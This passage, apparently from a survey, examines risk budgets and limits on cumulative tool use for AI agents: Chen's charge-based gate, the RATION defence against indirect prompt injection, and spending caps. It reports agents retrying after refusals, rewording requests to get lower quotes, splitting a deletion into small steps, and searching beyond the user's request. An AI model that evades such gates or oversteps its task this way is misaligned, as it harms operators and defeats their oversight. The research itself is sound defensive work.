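| 5,250 | 0% | $0 |
| 5,750 | 0% | $153.3 |
| 6,250 | 0% | $226.7 |
| 6,500 | 53.3% | $946.7 |
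| 8,000 | 53.3% | $947.5 |

Raising the budget by 4%, from 6,250 to 6,500, more than quadrupled the average loss, because the charge for dropping a table was about 6,359 and only the larger budget could cover it. The ungated runs lost about $1,075 on average, so at 6,500 the gate prevented only about 12% of the loss.

The airline replays show a similar jump. When the budget was raised from 500 to 750, it became large enough to cover flight reservations, and the estimated loss rose from 24.9 to 356.0.

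One charge of 6,359 uses as much of a cumulative budget as a hundred charges of 63.59. An operator who wants an agent to do a lot of routine work has to give it a large budget, which may be enough to allow a single disastrous action. Adding a ceiling on each action would fix this. In Chen's live tests, changing rows used about 5,750 units, so a ceiling of 6,000 would have allowed those changes and blocked the dropped table at any budget. Chen tested a fixed cap only as an alternative to the budget.

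The ceiling has to cover related actions together, or an agent could empty the table a few rows at a time. It should also apply to the possible loss rather than the charge. If risk means expected loss, the charge for the shop's deletion is only $100, so a ceiling on charges would do little to prevent the possible $200,000 loss.

### What agents do after a refusal

Replays keep the agent's proposals fixed, so they can't show how it reacts when the gate rejects one. Chen therefore ran three models live on a real database. One task was to retire a table that looked unused but that other work depended on, and the other was to clean up outdated rows. Each model attempted each task five times under each of five settings, for 150 runs in all.

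At a budget of 500, the gate prevented all of the assigned loss in all 30 runs, but a plain ban would have done the same because 500 units couldn't cover either harmful action. A call to the model failed in one of the 30 runs. At a budget of 6,500, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini dropped the table in every run. DeepSeek-V3.1 dropped it in two of five runs and never proposed the action in the other three, although the budget would have covered it.

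Chen also counted how many more chargeable actions each model proposed after its first refusal at the lower budget.

| Task | Model | Average further proposals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retire a table | GPT-4.1-mini | 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Retire a table | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 to 1.8 |
| Retire a table | GPT-5.4-mini | 2.0 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| Clean up rows | GPT-5.4-mini | 1.2 | 0.4 to 2.2 |
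| Clean up rows | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 to 2.0 |
| Clean up rows | GPT-4.1-mini | 2.4 | 2.0 to 2.8 |

The models' ranking reverses between the tasks. Each row has five runs and the intervals overlap, so the differences could be partly chance, and Chen doesn't claim a general ranking. The panel also left out the largest models. It is clearer that all three models usually kept trying after a refusal.

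A refused action uses none of the budget, so the agent can keep trying. The interface gives the same quote for the same request in the same state, but a reworded request may get a different one. If 2% of rewordings got a quote that was far too low, an agent that tried 20 independent rewordings would have a 33% chance of getting the action approved. To limit this, an operator could end the run after a few refusals.

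Repeated attempts also take up people's time. In the version of the gate that refers refused destructive actions to a person, the three models averaged 1.8 to 3.0 referrals per run on the table task. At that rate, a hundred similar tasks a day would produce 180 to 300 referrals for someone to read.

### Assigned losses and an untested premise

Chen assigned the losses in the live tests, using $1,350 for dropping the table and $700 for deleting the wrong rows. The corresponding charges were about 6,359 and 5,750, roughly five and eight times as much. Because the assigned losses were so far below the charges, these actions could not have broken the condition behind the budget guarantee. The tests therefore don't show whether the charges would cover real losses, which might range from zero to ruinous depending on the table.

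Charges that are far too high are also dangerous. An operator willing to lose $1,350 has to set a budget of at least 6,359 before the agent can drop a single table. The budget then no longer represents the loss the operator accepts, and the agent can take several times more undercharged actions than the operator intended.

Assigning losses is hard for reviewers too. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which proposes pricing insurance from records of agent runs, reviewers examined the reasoning behind the losses assigned to 300 coding runs. They accepted it fully in 53.7% of cases and partly in the rest. The paper states that such a review doesn't replace settling actual claims.

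Chen has not yet checked on separate data whether each charge covers the loss as often as the guarantee requires, but plans to.

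## Limits on accumulated tool use learned from past tasks

Chen's gate needs an estimate of the harm each action could do, and good estimates are hard to get. RATION doesn't need them. It counts what an agent does during a task and intervenes when the count is unusually high for that kind of task. Du and colleagues, from the AI search company Perplexity and from Purdue and Rutgers universities, published it in October 2026 as a form of *quantitative risk-based access control*. Such a system gives each access a number for its risk and uses the running total to help decide whether to allow the next one. Earlier versions tried to estimate the harm from each access, but they were designed for people reading secret documents.

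### Pricing access to a secret document

*Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2007), a report from IBM and the US Department of Defense, describes the problem that the JASON group studied in 2004. Security agencies needed to share information quickly, but their access rules were too rigid. Some had responded by making loose exceptions, but nobody added up the risk. JASON suggested tradable access tokens, each representing the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance read one document on a screen for one day. Other kinds of access would require more or less than one token. The JASON report didn't explain how to calculate a token's value.

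Cheng and colleagues proposed a formula:

risk = value of the information × probability of unauthorised disclosure.

Traditional multilevel security gives each document a sensitivity level and each person a clearance level, and refuses access if the document's level is higher. The new model, Fuzzy MLS, replaces that yes-or-no rule with a probability. One part of the probability covers deliberate leaks and depends on how tempting the document is:

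temptation = 10^(s − c) ÷ (11 − s),

probability of a deliberate leak = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − temptation)),

where s is the document's sensitivity and c is the reader's clearance. The numbers 10, 11 and 3 are sample settings. A second part covers accidental disclosure, which counts for more when the reader has little need for the information. Leaving that part out, a reader with level 5 clearance would face these risks:

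| Document level | Value | Chance of a deliberate leak | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,000 | 4.8% | 481 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 5.6% | 5,555 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 26.9% | 268,900 |
| 7 | 10,000,000 | Almost 100% | About 10,000,000 |

Reading one level above the clearance costs about 48 times as much as reading at it.

With these settings, even the most trusted reader has a 4.7% chance of leaking the least sensitive document. This figure comes from the shape of the curve, not from any record of leaks. Cheng and colleagues admit that their probabilities are guesses, but argue that every access rule is a guess about what people will do. They require only that the probability of a leak rise with the temptation to leak. Probabilities that meet only this requirement can be used to rank accesses by risk, as AURA's scores can, but not to add up risks in a ledger.

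Cheng and colleagues also proposed personal risk budgets, which work like a credit card. Access with a risk below a *soft boundary* uses none of the budget, and access above a *hard boundary* is forbidden. Access between the two is allowed with safeguards such as extra auditing, and the amount of risk above the soft boundary is deducted from the reader's budget. If the soft boundary is 6,000, reading the level 6 document in the table uses 262,900 of the budget, while level 5 documents use none, however many the person reads. Because risk below the soft boundary is never deducted, an organisation's total risk might exceed the sum of the personal budgets, although Cheng and colleagues claim that it always stays below that sum.

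Their prototype closed that gap by deducting the full risk. It controlled access to the results of System S, an experimental IBM program for analysing large flows of data. An organisation would cap its total risk and divide that cap among its employees. With each question, an employee stated the most risk they would spend on it, and the software looked for ways to answer within that amount. How to divide the cap remained a topic for further research.

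### Why few organisations adopted it

Du and colleagues tentatively suggested that ordinary permissions already served people well enough. Later research on the idea rarely got beyond a design and usually focused on estimating the risk of single accesses.

The estimates were probably another obstacle, because a security officer who refused somebody access would have had to defend a probability that nobody could check. *Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences* lists more problems with systems that, like Fuzzy MLS, use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Designers must choose among many ways of combining the rules, a malicious user may do damage before any safeguard takes effect, and estimating the risk may take too long.

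RATION avoids much of this by measuring only what software can count.

### Limits for one task

Suppose someone at the shop tells the agent to refund order 1182, paying no more than $50, and to send the customer one email. Du and colleagues assume that this request is trustworthy. The danger comes from material the agent reads while carrying it out, such as a customer's message with a hidden instruction to email the order history to a stranger. This attack is called *indirect prompt injection*.

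Before the agent starts, a language model called the Provisioner assigns the request to a category of similar tasks, such as refunds and returns. Each category has a list of permitted tools, made up of every tool that the agent used in harmless past runs. It also has three thresholds based on those runs:

- the total number of tool calls;
- the number of *write or execute calls*, which change stored data or contact someone outside;
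- the number of tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes text.

After choosing the category, the Provisioner records the request's *explicit limits*. These can restrict part of an action to permitted values, such as the customer's email address, cap the amount in one action (here $50), or cap a total across the whole task (here one email).

While the agent works, a simple program compares each proposed call with these rules. It blocks any call that breaks an explicit limit or uses an unlisted tool. If a call would take a total past a learned threshold, the program holds the call and prompts the agent to reread the request and consider whether the action is necessary. The agent can then drop the action or propose it again.

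The program doesn't use a language model, so its checks are quick and give the same answer every time. On one part of the tests, an agent with RATION used a total of 2.17 million tokens, compared with 1.63 million for an agent without it.

The Provisioner is less dependable. If it twice fails to produce a valid category, the task runs under the loosest rules, with no explicit limits, every tool available, and the highest thresholds of any category. An operator could instead refuse to start such a task.

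### Counts as substitutes for harm

The three totals that Du and colleagues call risks measure activity. Nobody estimates the probability of harm from one more tool call, and the totals aren't in units of loss, as Chen's charges are. A $50 refund and the deletion of a customer record each count as one write call, as under a rate limit, though the shop's charge for the deletion is 200 times as high. Reading a private file counts as a tool call but not as a write.

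Counting tool use is still useful because hijacked agents tend to do more. Du and colleagues compared runs of the same requests with and without an attack. The attacked runs made more tool calls, including more write or execute calls, and used more tokens. The difference was largest among the busiest runs. A high total is therefore evidence that something has gone wrong.

Limiting the number of calls works poorly against an attack that needs only one action. If refund tasks normally take three write calls and the threshold is ten, an injected instruction to delete one record will stay well below it. The list of permitted tools might stop the deletion, but not if a past refund task also deleted a record. Call limits are better suited to cases where harm grows with the number of calls, such as an agent that keeps restarting a service.

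RATION keeps the totals separate, so the operator doesn't have to decide how many tokens are as bad as one write call. Du and colleagues present RATION as a proof of concept and expect operators to add their own measures. The shop could total the dollars refunded or count the records deleted, which would track its losses more closely.

### False alarms and a threshold that rises

By default, each threshold is the 95th percentile of the harmless past runs, so about 5% of similar harmless runs will exceed it. The share that exceeds at least one of the three thresholds ranges from about 5%, if the same runs exceed all three, to about 15%, if different runs exceed each. Tool calls and tokens probably rise together, which would put the share below 15%. If the shop's agent handles thirty tasks a week, RATION would interrupt between one and five harmless ones in a typical week.

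The share of harmless runs interrupted can be higher when there is little history. With fewer than 20 past runs in a category, the "95th percentile" is the highest value on record. A new run that is exchangeable with nine old ones has up to a 10% chance of exceeding the highest of them, so three thresholds could interrupt up to 30% of harmless runs.

After each interruption, RATION multiplies the threshold by 1.5 so that it doesn't interrupt the agent at every later call. For example, a threshold of ten write or execute calls would rise to 15 after the first interruption.

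| Interruptions so far | Threshold | Calls possible before the next interruption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 22 |
| 3 | 33.75 | 33 |
| 4 | 50.6 | 50 |

After four interruptions, the threshold is about five times its first value, and after twelve its value is almost 1,300. An agent that responds each time that its action is necessary can keep going, so the learned thresholds don't cap the total as Chen's budget does. They give the agent repeated chances to check whether it has left its task, which may not help if the injected instruction has led it to treat the extra work as part of that task.

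Totals stated in the request don't rise. If the request allows one email, RATION blocks a second however often the agent proposes it. An operator could get similar protection for unstated totals by setting a fixed maximum above the learned threshold, say 30 calls, and requiring a person's approval to exceed it. Du and colleagues expect systems that work alongside people to ask the user when a call breaks a rule, and suggest the 99th percentile for operators who want fewer interruptions.

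### Results on four benchmarks

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four public sets of simulated tasks. DTap covers 14 fields, including medicine, finance and coding, and an automated attacker wrote its malicious instructions. AgentDyn has open-ended tasks in which the agent must adjust its plan as it learns more. The other two are ASB and AgentDojo, on which Lin and colleagues also tested DreamGuard. The researchers divided the requests in each set into five groups and took the limits for each group from harmless runs in the other four, so the limits for a task never came from runs of that task.

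The table gives the share of attacked runs in which the attacker succeeded and the share of runs in which the agent completed the user's task.

| Benchmark | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: RATION | Tasks completed under attack: no defence | Tasks completed under attack: RATION | Tasks completed without attack: no defence | Tasks completed without attack: RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
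| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 65.7% | 69.1% | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 55.1% | 57.3% | 68.3% | 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 58.2% | 76.9% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 47.5% | 59.0% | 77.8% | 80.0% |

None of the 13 other defences in the comparison had both a lower attack success rate and a higher task completion rate under attack. On DTap, for instance, a defence that fixed the agent's tools in advance cut the attack success rate to 11.2%, but the agent completed only 27.3% of its tasks under attack.

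The near-zero figures are less impressive than they look. The agent ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on DTap but an older model, GPT-4.1, on the other three benchmarks. Du and colleagues chose the older model because GPT-5.4 hardly needed a defence on two of them. Without one, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 0% of AgentDyn runs and 0.2% of AgentDojo runs, but in 43.2% of ASB runs.

DTap is therefore the most informative of the four, and RATION's effectiveness on it varied by field. Attack success fell from 40.6% to 4.0% in customer service, but only from 69.7% to 35.3% in coding and from 48.5% to 39.4% in medicine. Du and colleagues note that a tool that accepts free-form commands gives RATION less to check, which may explain the result for coding. Four other models showed a similar pattern. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, attack success fell from 81.6% to 9.5% in telecoms, but half of the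 attacks on coding tasks still succeeded.

Attacks adapted to RATION can succeed more often than the standard ones, though still less often than against an undefended agent.

### How much the totals contribute

Many of RATION's rules are ordinary checks on single actions, so the overall results don't show whether limiting accumulated tool use helps. Du and colleagues turned on the rules one group at a time in tests on AgentDyn and DTap's telecoms tasks.

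| Rules switched on | DTap telecoms: attack success | DTap telecoms: tasks completed under attack | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 80.6% | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| Explicit limits on single actions | 17.2% | 79.3% | 22.4% | 59.4% |
| Also explicit totals | 14.7% | 78.5% | 9.1% | 63.0% |
| Also the list of permitted tools | 6.4% | 77.0% | 5.9% | 63.6% |
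| Also learned totals | 6.4% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 57.3% |

On AgentDyn, the explicit totals cut attack success from 22.4% to 9.1%, and the learned totals cut it from 5.9% to 1.4%. Together they account for about a third of the whole reduction. On the telecoms tasks, the explicit totals cut attack success by only 2.5 points and the learned totals did not reduce it, so checks on single actions accounted for more than nine-tenths of the reduction.

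Because the learned totals came last, they could stop only the attacks that had passed every other rule. They might have stopped more if they had come first, but Du and colleagues don't report a test of the learned totals alone.

On AgentDyn, the learned totals prevented between four and five successful attacks per 100 attacked runs, but the agent completed about six fewer of the users' tasks. Both changes are larger than the usual variation between runs. When Du and colleagues ran the full system five times, attack success averaged 1.8% and task completion 58.5%, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. When there was no attack, task completion fell from 70.0% to 63.3%, but AgentDyn has only about 60 harmless tasks, so this is a difference of four tasks.

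It isn't clear why the agent lost those tasks. If interruptions were the cause, tighter thresholds should have made it lose more. But with thresholds at the 80th percentile, the agent completed slightly more tasks under attack (59.3%), and attack success was 1.1%. With thresholds at the highest recorded value, the figures were 59.1% and 1.0%. AgentDyn has only about 20 harmless tasks in each of its three fields, and RATION learned from four-fifths of them at a time. With so few tasks, its 95th percentile was probably the highest value anyway, so the small differences between these results would be mostly noise.

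Learning separate thresholds for each category also made little difference. Using a single set of rules for each field instead raised the attack success rate from 1.4% to 2.1% on AgentDyn and from 6.4% to 7.5% on the telecoms tasks.

### Agents that go wrong without an attacker

An agent can also overreach without being attacked. In one test, the agent had to get information from a web page that was missing. Trying a second address is reasonable, but some agents went on to search parts of the site the user had never mentioned. In another test, the site refused requests because the agent had sent too many.

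Without a defence, the agent acted unsafely in 83.3% of runs with a missing page and 11.1% of runs with refused requests. With RATION, it never acted unsafely in either kind of run, and it completed every task when the site worked normally. With the best of the other defences, the agent still acted unsafely in 25.0% of runs with a missing page.

Du and colleagues credit the running totals, which grow as the agent keeps searching. But they tested the system as a whole, and explicitly limiting the agent to the named address could have had the same effect. The tests also included only 12 tasks with a missing page and 18 with refused requests. Even if RATION failed 20% of the time, it would have about a 7% chance of getting through 12 independent tasks without a failure.

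### Histories that are missing or contaminated

A shop that has just installed its agent has no past runs from which to learn limits. Du and colleagues had a language model invent requests, ran the agent on them and set the limits from those runs. The attack success rate changed by less than one percentage point on all four benchmarks, but the agent sometimes became much less useful. On ASB, the share of tasks it completed when not under attack fell from 80.0% to 48.3%. The invented requests apparently didn't cover enough of what real users ask for.

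Real logs may also contain unnoticed attacks. The experiments used past runs known to contain none, but a shop could only assume this about its own. Suppose it has 100 past refund tasks, and the harmless ones never took more than ten write or execute calls. If five of the 100 were hijacked runs with 40 calls each, the 95th percentile would still be ten or less. With six, it would be 40. In a category with fewer than 20 past runs, one such attack would be enough to raise the percentile to 40. An unnoticed attack in a category of any size would also add every tool it used to the list of permitted tools, because that list has no percentile to filter out rare cases.

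## Trading limits and agent spending caps that did not stop losses

RATION compares its totals with their limits before each tool call runs. A total gives much less protection if the comparison comes afterwards or depends on somebody watching a screen. The trading firm Knight Capital lost hundreds of millions of dollars this way on 1 August 2012. Developers of AI agents have since made similar mistakes with much smaller sums.

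### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, an order router, split customers' orders into smaller ones where necessary and sent them to the exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the loss to an old feature of the router called Power Peg. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

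Power Peg filled a large order by sending small ones. A counter added up the shares traded and stopped the process once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter earlier in the router's code and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012, Knight updated its router for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. But a technician didn't copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that setting started Power Peg on the server that still had the old code. Power Peg kept sending small orders because the counter no longer stopped it. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers'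 orders were complete, but it didn't pass this on to the router.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so the size of a single trade would not have revealed the problem. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own and would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, compared with $440 million in Srivastava and Sah's calculation.

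### A $2 million limit that blocked nothing

The unwanted trades went into an internal account with a gross position limit of $2 million, which counted both shares owned and shares owed. By the end, the unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion, more than 3,300 times the limit. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit in less than a second.

Knight hadn't connected the limit to the program that sent orders. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after trades had gone through. The tool gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so staff had to know the limits and notice problems themselves. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate that morning. Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from because the account collected trades from several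 sources. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

Even an automatic stop that acted after the trades would have helped. Knight's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a ten-second delay would have added about $25 million, less than 0.4% of their final total. Knight already had automatic shutdowns based on profit and loss for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

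Some of Knight's trading groups also had position limits, but these didn't count unfilled orders that Knight had already sent to exchanges. Suppose a group with a $2 million limit holds $1.9 million in shares and has $500,000 of unfilled buy orders. A check that counts only completed trades would allow another $100,000 order, and the group would hold $2.5 million if all the orders were filled.

### Aggregate limits under Rule 15c3-5

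US regulators had already required brokers to prevent this kind of failure. Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, dates from November 2010 and covers brokers with direct access to exchanges. According to the SEC, a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to stop orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The limits cover each customer's combined orders and those of the firm as a whole. The SEC's order requires the limits to be appropriate but gives no dollar figure.

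The rule also requires controls that catch orders with an unreasonable price or size, individually or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it, which could have shown millions going out for 212 coming in. It did limit the price of each order, but that limit didn't apply to these 212 because they had arrived before the market opened.

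Brokers must review their controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied. But the staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the router failed or whether the monitoring tool could stop an order. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

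Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty to settle the first case the SEC had brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost.

### Sixty-three reports of overspending agents

Agents can run up bills quickly because model providers charge for every token. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed incidents, dating from 2023 to April 2026, in which agents built with popular software overspent. The incidents come from public fault reports on GitHub, a site where developers share code.

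Khan started with 21 projects that either offered a budget setting or had a report of runaway spending. Khan searched for terms such as "budget" and "infinite loop", found 167 candidate reports and kept 110. These were the 63 incidents, 28 cases in which maintainers acknowledged that a spending limit was missing or broken, 14 requests for such a limit and five borderline cases. The figure of 63 is approximate because the line between an incident and a request wasn't always clear.

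The largest reported loss was one user's unintended bill of about $2,150. Overspending recurs across the catalogued projects, but the catalogue can't show how common it is because Khan chose the projects partly for having this problem. In a separate group of 20 popular projects chosen without the spending keywords, Khan found similar reports in 12, though only one person classified them.

Khan sorted all 110 reports by type of failure:

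| Type of failure | Reports |
|---|---|
| Repeated retries | 27 |
| Costs that were hard to observe | 22 |
| Prompts that kept growing | 13 |
| Extra costs from stored data | 13 |
| Missing or broken spending limit | 12 |
| Work passed to several agents | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently ignored | 6 |
| Unexpectedly expensive images or other media | 6 |

In one report, a single image became a prompt of more than 254,000 tokens. The counts are rough because many reports fit more than one type and a second reviewer's sorting matched Khan's only moderately well.

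Khan found no reports of overruns prevented before they cost users money. That isn't surprising, because people rarely file fault reports when a spending limit works.

### The cost of checking after each call

Suppose the shop gives its agent $10 a day for model fees, and the agent has spent $9.50. A program that checks the total after each call sees that the agent is under the cap and lets it continue. If the next call costs $3, the total reaches $12.50 before the program stops the agent. The overrun is

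spending before the call + cost of the call − cap = $9.50 + $3 − $10 = $2.50.

Spending was below the cap before the last call, so the overrun is always smaller than the cost of that call. This may be acceptable if every call costs a few cents. But Khan's catalogue includes a single call that used up to 2 million tokens, which would cost $6 at $3 per million.

A program that checks spending before a call has to estimate the cost, because the length of the model's answer isn't known in advance, though the agent can limit it. Khan's program, also called Token Budgets, deliberately estimates high, based on the size of the request and the longest permitted answer. It refuses the call if the estimate exceeds the remaining balance.

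Khan compared this with five other controls on an agent stuck in a retry loop, using a two-cent cap and 30 runs per control.

| Control | What it checks | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Number of steps | 30 of 30 |
| CrewAI | Number of iterations | 30 of 30 |
| AutoGen | Number of turns | 30 of 30 |
| Cost check modelled on AgentGuard | Spending, after each call | 30 of 30 |
| LiteLLM | Spending, after each call | 30 of 30 |
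| Token Budgets | Estimated spending, before each call | 0 of 30 |

Khan set the model to give the least varied answers, so the runs of each control were almost identical, and 30 runs are little more than one test. The first three controls limit steps rather than money, but Khan included them because operators sometimes use them in place of a spending cap. In another test, agents with this kind of limit spent up to about 14 times the cap. Khan built the AgentGuard-style check for the experiment, so its result may not apply to the commercial product.

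Token Budgets never exceeded the cap in 160 runs with more varied answers, which is stronger evidence. A four-line Python counter did just as well in a single-agent test when it used the same estimates. Another Python version checked before each call but still overspent because its estimates were too low.

High estimates can also block tasks that the remaining budget would cover. In a trial with a five-cent cap, Token Budgets allowed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18 with almost a cent unspent. The completed tasks had cost about 0.18 cents each, but the program reserved more than five times the typical cost, so it had to reserve about a cent for the next one. Khan was able to make the estimates nearly exact by having the provider count the tokens in each request first, but this added between one and two seconds to each call.

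### Two agents with $10 left

Checking the balance before each action isn't enough if two agents share it. If $10 remains and both agents check before either spends, two $8 actions can both pass the check, and the agents spend $16.

| Step | Check now, deduct later | Check and deduct together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent A sees $10 and may act | Agent A reserves $8, leaving $2 |
| 2 | Agent B sees $10 and may act | Agent B asks for $8 and gets a refusal |
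| 3 | Both spend $8 | Agent A spends its $8 |
| Final balance | −$6 | $2 |

In the middle column, B checks the balance before the program has deducted A's money. An *atomic* reservation prevents this by making the check and the deduction a single step that no other request can interrupt. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's ledger and the bind step in Chen's interface both work this way.

Khan reproduced the problem with three agents sharing a budget of 60 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent). Each agent's call cost 23 units. When the program checked the budget before each call and deducted the cost afterward, all three agents ran and spent a total of 69 units in all 30 trials. When the program instead checked the budget and reserved an estimated 31 units per call in a single step, only one agent could run, because two reservations would have come to 62 units. Spending stayed within the budget,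 but a second call would also have fit, since two calls actually cost 46 units.

Dividing the money in advance also prevents the overdraft. With 20 units each, none of the three agents could cover the 31-unit estimate, so none ran. When Khan raised the budget to 100, each agent got 33 units and all three ran, again spending 69 in total. Khan wrote this version in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject code that copies a budget or spends it twice. A correctly written reservation in Python achieved the same result, but a programmer can forget to write one.

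### Charging for an unknown outcome

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system of the same name that runs agents and controls their access to files, other programs and outside services. It handles budget reservations both when an action uses less than the maximum reserved for it and when the agent never finds out whether the action happened. Its budgets cover resources such as tool calls, tokens, bytes and computing time, and an agent's usage also counts against every agent above it in the chain that created it.

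For an action with a usage limit, it works as follows:

1. It records what it is about to do and reserves the most that the action may use, in a single database update.
2. It checks again that the agent still has permission, then sends the request.
3. It records the outcome as completed, failed or unknown.
4. It replaces the reserved maximum with the actual usage, if known.

Agent libOS doesn't budget money, but the same rules would work for a purchase of up to $8.

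| Outcome | Final charge |
|---|---|
| The request definitely never left | $0 |
| The purchase went through for $5 | $5 |
| The connection failed after the request left | $8, unless better information becomes available |

The last rule matters because a lost reply doesn't mean the purchase failed. With $10 available, an agent might buy something for $8 and never receive the confirmation. If the ledger returned the $8, the agent could try again and spend $16 in total. Agent libOS keeps the charge on the ledger and doesn't repeat the request automatically. It can check whether the purchase went through only if developers have given it a way to ask the service.

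This caution can use up a budget even when nothing has happened. If a service breaks down and five $2 requests end without an answer, they use up a $10 budget, although all five may have failed. Someone would then have to check with the service before returning the money to the budget.

Zhang tested recovery by crashing Agent libOS at six points in a task, and it passed all six tests. The tests checked for repeated requests and other faults, but not for reservations that were too small. Agent libOS can't undo an action that has taken effect, so if it then fails to record the usage, it keeps the reservation open until it can settle the charge.

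### What money caps leave out

A spending cap misses any harm that isn't part of an action's price. For example, a call that costs one cent in model fees could delete customer records worth $200,000. Knight's limit had a similar gap because it measured the firm's own positions, but Knight's mistaken trades also moved share prices and gave some other investors worse prices.

The shop can track estimated harm instead of fees and keep much of the same bookkeeping, including atomic reservations. Actions already under way still have to count against the budget. If the connection fails during a deletion, the estimated harm should stay counted, and a retry should be counted again.

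Refunds work differently for risk budgets than for spending caps. An agent that reserves $8 and spends $5 has $3 left over. But the $100 charge for a deletion is the average harm across all deletions, including the many that go well, so the shop should return it only if the deletion never started. If the shop also refunded deletions that went well, the agent could keep deleting records until one went wrong.

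A spending cap can also use a firm maximum cost for each call, whereas no setting limits how much harm a deletion can do. An agent can usually limit the cost of a call by limiting the length of the answer, although for some models providers also charge for hidden reasoning that this limit doesn't cover.

Spending estimates are also easier to correct than estimates of harm, because a bill follows, while the shop gets no equivalent bill for a wrongly deleted record. Khan simulated a provider that reports only part of an agent's usage, a fault described in some real reports. When the provider reported half of the true cost, 666 of 1,000 runs exceeded the cap. When it reported a fifth, every run exceeded the cap, by an average of 138%. Comparing the ledger with the true bill after every three calls cut the average overrun to 23%, though 593 runs still went over.

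## Many agents sharing one budget, and what correlated failures do to it

An atomic reservation stops two agents from spending the same money, but only if both draw on one budget. If a company gives each agent its own limit, fifty agents can all stay within their limits and still lose far more between them than the company would accept. This is most likely when one event prompts them all to act at once. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler designed the irreversibility budget for this situation and tested it on a simulated group of purchasing agents.

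### One purchase, three ledgers

In the simulation, fifty agents buy supplies for one company. Each may spend up to $50,000 per purchase, and the company will accept losses of up to $250,000 in a trading day. The residual loss on a purchase is whatever the company can't recover by cancelling the order or getting a refund. The charge for a purchase is its *residual value at risk*, the amount that this loss stays below 95% of the time. The company recovers 75% of a purchase's value on average, but in the worst 5% of cases it loses more than 52%. A $15,000 purchase therefore has an expected loss of $3,750 and a charge of $7,800.

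Each purchase counts against three ledgers, which belong to the agent, the workflow it is part of, and the company. The gate allows the purchase only if, in every one of them,

reserved charges + confirmed charges + new charge ≤ budget.

If the company's ledger stands at $245,000, the gate refuses a $7,800 charge even to an agent that has bought nothing all day.

As in Chen's interface, the charge against the budget depends on what an action does, not on what the agent calls it. A trusted program sets the charge. If it doesn't recognise the action, it uses the highest charge that could apply.

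### Overdrafts of up to 48 times the limit

Each simulated run has 1,000 time steps. An agent normally has a 0.05% chance of proposing a purchase at each step, but a price alert raises this to 5% for 50 steps. At those rates, fifty agents propose about 24 purchases outside the alert and 125 during it. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler compared the shared budget with local gates, which limit the size of each purchase and how often each agent may buy. Their results are averages over 300 runs.

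| Number of agents | Loss with local gates, as a multiple of the limit | Loss with a shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the limit | About 0.48 |
| 50 | 2.4 | About 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 | About 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 | About 0.48 |

With fifty agents, the local gates approved every purchase, and the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs. The company never exceeded the limit with the shared budget, and losses stopped at about half the limit because the charges are about twice the average loss.

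The 48-fold overdraft depends on keeping the limit at $250,000 while the number of agents grows. In the three larger groups, each agent adds about $12,000 to the loss, so the total rises in proportion to the number of agents. A company with 1,000 purchasing agents might accept a larger loss than one with 50.

Splitting the $250,000 equally among fifty agents would also keep the total within the limit, but each would get $5,000, too little for a $15,000 purchase. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tried a circuit breaker, which stops every agent once the observed losses reach the limit. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when the breaker received loss data immediately, and at 2.2 times when the data arrived 50 steps late.

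The shared budget allowed only 14% of the purchases proposed during the alert. Those purchases used up the budget, so ordinary purchases had to wait for the next window. Letting a person approve up to 50 extra purchases per window restored 93% of the ordinary work after the alert, but added $75,000 in approved exposure.

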